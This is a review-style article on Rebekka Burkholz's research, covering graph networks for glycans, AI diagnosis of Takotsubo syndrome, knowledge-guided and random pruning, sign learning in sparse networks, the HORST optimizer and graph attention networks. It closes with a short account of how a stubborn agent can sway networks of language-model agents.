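Glycans are sugar molecules, often branched, that cover the surface of cells, and many viruses attach to them. An earlier model, SweetTalk, treated them as sentences made of three-sugar "words", which loses part of the branching. Burkholz, Quackenbush and Bojar (2021), in *Using graph convolutional neural networks to learn a representation for glycans*, replaced SweetTalk with SweetNet, a graph neural network whose nodes are the sugars and the chemical bonds between them. Neighbouring nodes exchange information in three rounds, then the model summarizes all the nodes and makes a prediction. Burkholz was first author and Daniel Bojar, of the University of Gothenburg, was the lead contact.

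Most tasks were to identify where a glycan comes from, at levels from the broadest biological group down to one of 581 species. The team trained on 80 percent of the glycans and tested on the rest, averaging the results over five runs.

| Predicted property | SweetTalk | SweetNet |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Family | 46.6% | 55.4% |
| Genus | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| Species | 36.5% | 44.3% |
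| Provokes an immune response | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| Associated with disease-causing organisms | 89.1% | 89.7% |

SweetNet gained most on tasks with many possible answers and few examples of each, and it overtook SweetTalk with only a third of the training data. On the last task, a simpler variant without one of the wide layers did even better, at 91.9 percent.

The team also predicted how strongly influenza proteins bind to glycans, using 126,894 measurements. SweetNet's mean squared error was 0.735, against 0.873 for SweetTalk. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, so most of the variation remains unexplained. The measurements involve only 339 different viral proteins, and a random split puts nearly all of them in both the training and the test data, so the score is weak evidence about new strains. A version trained on influenza and other viruses gave a more encouraging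 result. One of the glycans it ranked highest for rotaviruses was not in the training data and contained a structure from human milk that laboratory work had already linked to these viruses.

Uneven data are another limitation. When the researchers grouped animals by their glycans, humans ended up with pigs, cows and mice instead of with other primates. They suspect this partly reflects how thoroughly biologists have studied the glycans of these species.

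Bojar's group has kept using the design. *LectinOracle* applies it to lectins (proteins that bind glycans), and *The Role of Fucose-Containing Glycan Motifs Across Taxonomic Kingdoms* applies it to 22,888 glycans from 2,171 species. *GlyNet*, from a different group, also keeps the branches that SweetTalk flattens, but uses an ordinary neural network that takes small branched fragments as input.

### Takotsubo syndrome and heart attack

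Burkholz's contribution is hardest to judge in the heart disease work, which began in Buhmann's group in Zurich. Takotsubo syndrome is a sudden weakening of the heart, often after severe stress. Its symptoms are much like those of a heart attack, but the treatment is different. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography Diagnostics*, Laumer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to distinguish the two conditions on ultrasound videos. They had 224 patients with each condition, matched by age, sex and an electrocardiogram feature, and used 228 patients for training and the other 220 for testing.

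The model classified 74.8 percent of the test patients correctly, while four practising cardiologists averaged 64.4 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The cardiologists had only the ultrasound, whereas in a hospital they would also have blood tests, the patient's history and usually an X-ray of the coronary arteries. The comparison tests only the reading of ultrasound, so it doesn't show that the model would diagnose patients better than a doctor.

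The study was also retrospective, using patients whose diagnosis was already known. A comment in the same issue, *Validating Deep Learning to Distinguish Takotsubo Syndrome From Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Wehbe and Thomas, 2022), carried the subtitle "Beware of Shortcuts". A shortcut is a feature that happens to separate the groups in the data but is unrelated to the disease. This is a risk here because the heart attack patients came from a Zurich registry and the Takotsubo patients from several centres, so the model could separate the groups by differences in equipment or recording.

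Equal groups are also unrealistic. *Machine learning electrocardiography model to differentiate takotsubo syndrome from myocardial infarction* (2025), a Swedish study that used ECGs instead of ultrasound, had 507 Takotsubo patients and 14,978 controls. At that ratio, a test that is right for 75 percent of each group would produce about ten false Takotsubo diagnoses for every correct one. Christian Templin, the last author of the ultrasound study, has since worked on a score based on blood markers, which Wenzl, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) presented in *Takotsubo syndrome diagnosis*.

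Burkholz appears in the middle of a long author list. The team analysed the data between September 2019 and June 2021, after she had moved to Harvard, so the result reflects the project she helped to start more than her own methods.

### Pruning with biological knowledge

A method called DASH combines Burkholz's work on biology and sparsity. It starts from PHOENIX, a neural network that Hossain, Fanfani and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Biologically informed NeuralODEs for genome-wide regulatory dynamics*. PHOENIX uses the current activity of all the genes to predict how fast each gene's activity is changing. But what it learns is spread over many thousands of weights, so a biologist can't easily tell which factor regulates which gene.

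Pruning should help, but the usual methods keep the largest weights, and those need not correspond to real biological links. Hossain, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics*, added existing knowledge to the decision. For a network with one layer, each connection gets the score

Ω = (1 − λ)|W| + λ|K|,

where |W| is the size of its weight, suitably rescaled, and K is the strength of the prior evidence for that link, taken from DNA sequences as in OTTER. The method trains the network for a while, removes the connections with the lowest scores, and repeats. Take a weight of 0.8 with no prior evidence and a weight of 0.3 with K = 1. At λ = 0 the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so the second connection goes first. At λ = 0.5 they are 0.4 and 0.65, and the first one goes. The researchers choose λ by testing on data held back from training. PHOENIX has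 two layers, so they use known protein interactions to guide the first and require the two layers together to match K.

They then compared the links in the pruned networks with the true links in simulated data, and with ChIP-seq results for breast cancer and yeast. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real links found and the share of absent links correctly left out. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average.

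| Pruning based on | Simulated, 350 genes | Breast cancer | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Weights only (λ = 0) | 70.9% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Prior knowledge only (λ = 1) | 87.3% | 95.7% | 79.2% |
| Both (DASH) | 90.7% | 95.7% | 88.4% |

DASH removed 93 to 97 percent of the weights. On the real data, pruning by weights alone produced equally sparse networks, but they matched the known biology no better than chance.

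The breast cancer figure is the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. The selected λ was 0.995 for the first layer and 0.95 for the second, so DASH relied almost entirely on prior knowledge and did no better than prior knowledge alone. At these settings, a connection that K doesn't support is unlikely to survive, however useful it is for prediction. Yeast is the better test, since λ was 0.75 and the measurements added nine percentage points. The advantage was only two points when the comparison used a separate yeast network, which biologists had built by switching factors on and watching the response.

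Prediction improved much less. On simulated data, the average error fell from 0.0030 to 0.0024, but with a wide margin of uncertainty. For breast cancer it hardly changed, and for yeast it rose from 0.0484 with the unpruned network to 0.0527 with DASH. *Reshaping artificial intelligence for better performance*, a press statement from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, nevertheless credits DASH with significantly better predictive performance. The case for DASH is that it makes the model readable with little loss of accuracy.

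The breast cancer model pointed to signalling by heme, an iron-containing molecule that earlier research had connected with the disease, and to two regulators, PBX1 and FOXM1, as possible drug targets. These findings are still hypotheses. The data came from 198 patients, each measured only once, whom a computer had arranged in an estimated order of disease progression. The paper reports no laboratory test of the two targets.

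Burkholz shared the senior role with Quackenbush, and her SPARSE-ML grant helped pay for the work. Jonas Fischer, one of the two first authors, warned in the Max Planck statement that significantly flawed prior knowledge can bias the results. The researchers therefore expect DASH to be most useful in fields such as physics and materials science, where the prior knowledge has held up for decades.

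## Experiments on training smaller neural networks

The existence theorems don't show whether any practical algorithm can find a good subnetwork. Experiments on photographs can't settle this alone, because nobody knows how small the smallest good subnetwork for such a task is. If an algorithm fails at 99 percent sparsity, the algorithm may be poor, or there may be no good subnetwork that sparse.

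### Planted tickets

In *Plant 'n' Seek* (2021), Jonas Fischer and Burkholz avoided this problem by designing very sparse networks that solve a given task, planting them in larger random networks and running existing pruning algorithms on the result. If, for example, the planted network has 100 weights and an algorithm needs 5,000 for the same accuracy, the algorithm is at fault, because a much smaller solution was available.

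The algorithms showed trends similar to those in image studies, but they failed to find the sparsest tickets. Fischer and Burkholz concluded that the algorithms, not the tasks, probably limited sparsity at the time. Their tasks were artificial, so the similar trends on images are the main reason to think that the conclusion applies to other tasks.

### Random pruning

The cheapest way to choose a mask is to draw it at random before training. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, calculated how much wider such a network must be to represent a given target network. At sparsity s, any particular connection is missing with probability s. If the random network has q copies of a target node, all q chances to make one of that node's connections are missing with probability s^q. For a layer with m connections to succeed with probability at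 least 1 − δ, it is enough that

q ≥ log(2m/δ) / log(1/s).

One of their examples has 128 hidden nodes and 10 outputs, so m = 1,280, with δ = 0.001. The formula requires 22 copies of each hidden node at 50 percent sparsity, 141 at 90 percent and about 1,470 at 99 percent. At 90 percent, the output layer keeps roughly 18,000 weights to represent 1,280. Most of these are surplus, which suggests that a random mask is a good starting point for pruning but should be pruned further. The three researchers also proved that some targets need this growth in width. Their theorem, like the lottery ticket theorems, shows only that suitable weights exist.

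Burkholz and her co-authors tested fixed random masks on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an image recognition network. When every layer kept about the same number of weights, accuracy was 93.2 percent at 90 percent sparsity, 89.3 percent at 99 percent and 68.7 percent at 99.9 percent. Pruning the same share of every layer gave only 82.7 percent accuracy at 99 percent sparsity. RiGL, a method that moves connections during training, raised accuracy at 99.9 percent sparsity from 68.7 to 78.9 percent.

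The comparison with pruning that needs more computation used ResNet-18, another image network, on CIFAR-10. Frankle and Carbin's iterative procedure, starting from the full network, reached 93.4 percent accuracy at 90 percent sparsity and 91.4 percent at 99 percent. Starting from a random mask that had already removed 70 percent of the weights, it reached 93.5 and 90.7 percent at the same sparsities. A scheme that kept a larger share of the early layers reached 92.2 percent at 99 percent sparsity. Removing the first 70 percent of the weights at random therefore caused little or no loss of accuracy. Even the search for strong lottery tickets worked when it started from a network that was already 80 percent sparse.

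### Why signs matter

A random mask still performs worse than step-by-step pruning at high sparsity, partly because of what happens to the weights between pruning steps. Iterative magnitude pruning resets them to their initial values, while weight rewinding resets them to values from early in the full network's training. Learning rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

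Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, explained the advantage of the last method with a network that has a single hidden node. It computes a·φ(wx), where φ is the ReLU, and has to learn the function φ(x). The two weights start with the same absolute value, and very small training steps keep it that way. Success depends on their signs:

- If w is negative, the node responds only to negative inputs, for which the right answer is zero. Training shrinks the output to zero and stops.
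- If w is positive and a is negative, the output has the wrong sign. Training pushes a up towards zero, but w shrinks with it. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so both get stuck at zero.

Only one of the four sign combinations works, so random signs fail three times out of four. Extra inputs help, even if they are irrelevant to the task, because they make the node respond to some examples with a positive x even when the weight on x is negative. If a is positive, training can then turn that weight positive. Pruning then removes the extra inputs. Learning rate rewinding keeps the corrected sign, while iterative magnitude pruning restores the wrong one and fails. Learning rate rewinding therefore succeeds in two of the four cases.

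Experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 categories) and Tiny ImageNet showed a similar pattern. Learning rate rewinding settled most signs in the early rounds, when the networks still had many weights, while under weight rewinding signs kept flipping. When Gadhikar and Burkholz gave weight rewinding the mask and signs from learning rate rewinding, it matched that method's accuracy on the CIFAR data, even though they still reset the sizes of the weights each round.

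In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with ResNet-50 at 90 percent sparsity on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. They took masks from three methods that use information from a dense network: RiGL, AC/DC (which alternates between dense and sparse training) and STR (which gradually shrinks small weights to zero). They then trained new networks that inherited only part of what each method had learned.

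| Inherited from the original run | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Mask and final signs | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Mask and final sizes of weights | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Mask only | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

The signs account for nearly the whole difference, and they settle early. Signs from the tenth epoch (a pass through the training data) already brought AC/DC and RiGL within a point of the original result, though STR was still two points short. This explains the gap but doesn't close it, because the signs come from the compute-intensive training that a sparse start is supposed to avoid.

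Frankle and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that signs alone weren't enough. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), which builds on Gadhikar and Burkholz's finding, attributes this to the network's normalization layers. These layers' scaling factors start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, so the information they gain in training is in their size.

### Repeated training

Learning rate rewinding also trains the network many times over, which could help by itself. To isolate this effect, Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024), in *Cyclic Sparse Training*, trained networks with fixed random masks for the same number of cycles. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the random mask reached 92.2 percent accuracy at 59 percent sparsity, compared with 92.0 percent for learning rate rewinding. At higher sparsity the random mask did worse, with 90.5 percent against 91.7 at 79 percent sparsity, and 85.7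 against 89.1 at 95 percent. On ImageNet, it did as well as learning rate rewinding only up to 20 percent sparsity.

A good mask apparently helps only weights that fit it, so a better mask alone may not explain the remaining gap. The mask from learning rate rewinding did no better than a random one when the researchers gave it new random weights, but it recovered its full accuracy with weights from a dense network that had been trained briefly. Adnan and colleagues (2025), at the University of Calgary and elsewhere, have since approached the same problem by rearranging a mask to suit new random starting weights.

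Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz proposed SCULPT as a remedy. It trains a randomly masked network for several cycles, removes the smallest weights in one more pruning step and retrains for one cycle. SCULPT matched learning rate rewinding on CIFAR-100 when it started at 50 percent sparsity and on ImageNet when it started at 20 percent, but not on CIFAR-10. It needs fewer cycles than rewinding only for final sparsities above about 95 percent on the CIFAR datasets and 74 percent on ImageNet.

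### Writing each weight as a product

Another approach is reparameterization: replace a weight θ by a product m·w and train both factors. If g is the slope of the error with respect to θ, a small step of size η changes m by −ηwg and w by −ηmg. The product then changes by approximately

−η(m² + w²)g,

whereas ordinary training would change it by −ηg. Small steps leave the difference β = m² − w² almost constant, and since (m² + w²)² = (m² − w²)² + 4m²w², the extra factor is

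m² + w² = √(β² + 4θ²).

Gadhikar and colleagues write this factor as √(θ² + β), which differs only in how they scale the constants. With β = 1, the factor is 4.1 for a weight of 2 and 1.0 for a weight of 0.1. With β close to zero, the factors are 4 and 0.2, so the large weight learns 20 times as fast as the small one, and a weight at zero doesn't move.

Tom Jacobs and Burkholz used this effect to make networks sparse in *Mask in the Mirror* (2024). Weight decay, a standard technique, penalizes the squares of all trained numbers. Here it penalizes m² + w², which is at least 2|θ| for a given product θ = mw, so it can act like a penalty on |θ|. Such a penalty pushes a weight equally hard all the way to zero, whereas an ordinary penalty on θ² weakens as the weight shrinks and leaves small weights in place. Weight decay also reduces β, and training gradually shifts from a preference for many small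 weights to a preference for a few large ones. The network starts dense, and the mask emerges during training.

Sign-In uses the same product for nearly the opposite purpose, to help weights change sign. A small β prevents these changes, so the method resets β to 1 at regular intervals without changing θ. For θ = 0.6, the new factors are about 1.13 and 0.53. After training, the developer multiplies the factors and stores only the result.

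In the one-node problem, Sign-In solves the case when only the node's outer weight a has the wrong sign, provided a has a large enough β relative to w, and extra inputs solve the case when only w does. In simulations, combining the two solved all four cases. No smooth rewriting of the weights can replace the extra inputs, because w would have to pass through zero, where the node outputs zero for every input and training receives no signal. This proof applies to one node, so it doesn't rule out a substitute for dense training in larger networks.

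The ImageNet results with ResNet-50 show how much of the gap remains:

| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 73.87% | 71.56% | 68.72% |
| Random mask with Sign-In | 74.12% | 72.19% | 69.38% |
| AC/DC | 75.83% | 74.75% | 72.59% |

Sign-In closed between an eighth and a fifth of the gap. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, where accuracy at 90 percent sparsity rose from 86.3 to 87.8 percent. Adding Sign-In to AC/DC made almost no difference.

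### Sparse transformers

Most of these experiments use older types of image networks. Transformers, the design behind current language models, lose more accuracy when pruned. In *HORST*, Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026) attribute this to the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into training steps. The usual optimizer, AdamW, changes all weights by roughly similar amounts, which keeps training stable but spreads the solution over many weights of similar size.

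HORST follows each AdamW step with a multiplication. If u is the amount that Adam, the core of AdamW, subtracts from a weight, the new weight is

θ_new = θ′ · exp(−α · sign(θ′) · u),

where θ′ is the weight after the ordinary step. With α = 5 and u = −0.01, a positive weight grows by a further 5 percent. A weight of 1 gains 0.05, but a weight of 0.01 gains only 0.0005. Large weights again move faster, as with the product, but the network doesn't have to store two numbers for each. The multiplication never changes a sign, so the ordinary step has to do that. The order matters too, since Adam's rescaling would largely cancel a multiplication applied to the slopes beforehand.

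The three researchers trained two image transformers, DeiT-small and DeiT-base (about 22 and 86 million weights), on ImageNet, using AC/DC to prune them.

| Model and optimizer | 70% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, AdamW | 71.6% | 67.1% | 59.6% |
| DeiT-small, HORST | 78.4% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| DeiT-base, AdamW | 76.2% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| DeiT-base, HORST | 78.9% | 78.6% | 76.8% |

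These gains are much larger than Sign-In's. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because the team searched for good values of HORST's extra settings but describes no similar search for AdamW. With 600 epochs of training instead of 300, however, HORST still led by 79.0 to 73.8 percent on DeiT-small at 70 percent sparsity, in a single run. HAM, an earlier optimizer from the group that uses the raw slope in the multiplication, barely improved on AdamW at 90 percent sparsity.

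In a harder test, on language, the team trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, using AdamW and HORST, then pruned it once without retraining. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Before pruning, AdamW was slightly ahead, at 23.5 against 23.6 for HORST. At 40 percent sparsity, perplexity was 86.5 with AdamW and 44.2 with HORST, and at 50 percent it was 237 and 70. HORST limited the damage, but a perplexity of 70 is still about three times that of the unpruned model. The sparsity percentages exclude the first and last blocks and the word embeddings, which were not pruned. GPT-2 Small is also tiny compared with current language models, so the result is weak evidence about pruning those.

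SparseOpt, which Adnan, Jain and colleagues, including Burkholz, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses another obstacle, which is that normalization layers can skew the slopes in a sparse network. If a node keeps 9 of its 900 incoming connections, for instance, its signal typically varies about a tenth as much as before. Normalization scales the signal back up about tenfold, which also increases the slopes for the remaining weights. The increase is smaller for nodes that lost fewer connections, so the same learning rate no longer suits every node.

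### Speed and memory

These accuracy figures do not show that a sparse network takes less time or memory to run. Jacobs and colleagues report no savings in either for HORST, and AC/DC trains the dense network for part of the run. The savings from SCULPT are in training cycles, not hours. Sign-In doubles the number of trained parameters, although its paper cites a measurement by Ziyin and Wang in which this kind of product added only about 5 percent to ResNet-50's training time.

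Critics of unstructured sparsity, in which the zeros can be anywhere, object that it rarely speeds up ordinary chips. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and looking up scattered weights can take longer than multiplying by the zeros. Removing 90% of the weights also doesn't make the network ten times smaller, because the positions of the remaining weights must be stored too. With 16 bits for each remaining weight and one bit per original connection to mark which ones remain, storage averages 2.6 bits per original weight, which makes the network about six times smaller.

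The best reply is that some hardware can already run sparse networks faster if the pattern of zeros is regular enough. The Nvidia A100 chips on which the group trained its transformers can skip two zeros in every group of four weights. At 90 percent sparsity, a random mask would leave at least two zeros in 99.6 percent of groups, but the chip would still skip only half the multiplications. Larger gains need other patterns or special software. Lasby and colleagues (2023), among them Yani Ioannou, keep the same number of connections at every node for this reason. The reply holds for structured masks, but most of the Burkholz group's results are for unstructured ones.

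### Graphs and AI agents

The group's work on graph neural networks starts from a similar difficulty in training. Its website, Relational ML, lists two papers by Nimrah Mustafa and Burkholz on graph attention networks, under NeurIPS 2023 and ICML 2024. The first, *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, found that training ties the sizes of a node's incoming and outgoing weights together, much as it ties a and w in the one-node problem. With the usual initialization, many weights hardly change during training, especially in deep networks, but starting from balanced weights helps. The second, *GATE*, adds a way to switch off neighbours that are irrelevant to the task, which the networks otherwise have difficulty ignoring.

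*Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (ICML 2026) examines how much of this learning is necessary. It replaces the learned combination of information from neighbours with fixed summaries computed in advance, which an ordinary neural network takes as inputs. For example, if a node's neighbours have the values 2, 4 and 9, the summaries could be their average, 5, and their maximum, 9. This method can rival a graph neural network. The result is partly a criticism of the benchmarks, since a task that simple summaries can solve is a weak test of learned ones.

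The group's 2026 workshop papers on AI agents return to the subject of Burkholz's doctorate, with language models in place of banks. Each agent reads what its neighbours write and may revise its own answer, so an error can spread along the links. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* concerns agents that influence others without changing their own position. In a standard model of opinion formation, one such agent can draw all the others to its position. Suppose four nodes are all linked, one always holds the value 1, and the other three start at 0 and repeatedly adopt the average of all four. The three move to 0.25, then to 0.44, and gradually approach 1, without any node failing as a bank does in a threshold cascade. The weight each agent gives to its neighbours therefore matters as much for security as the pattern of links.
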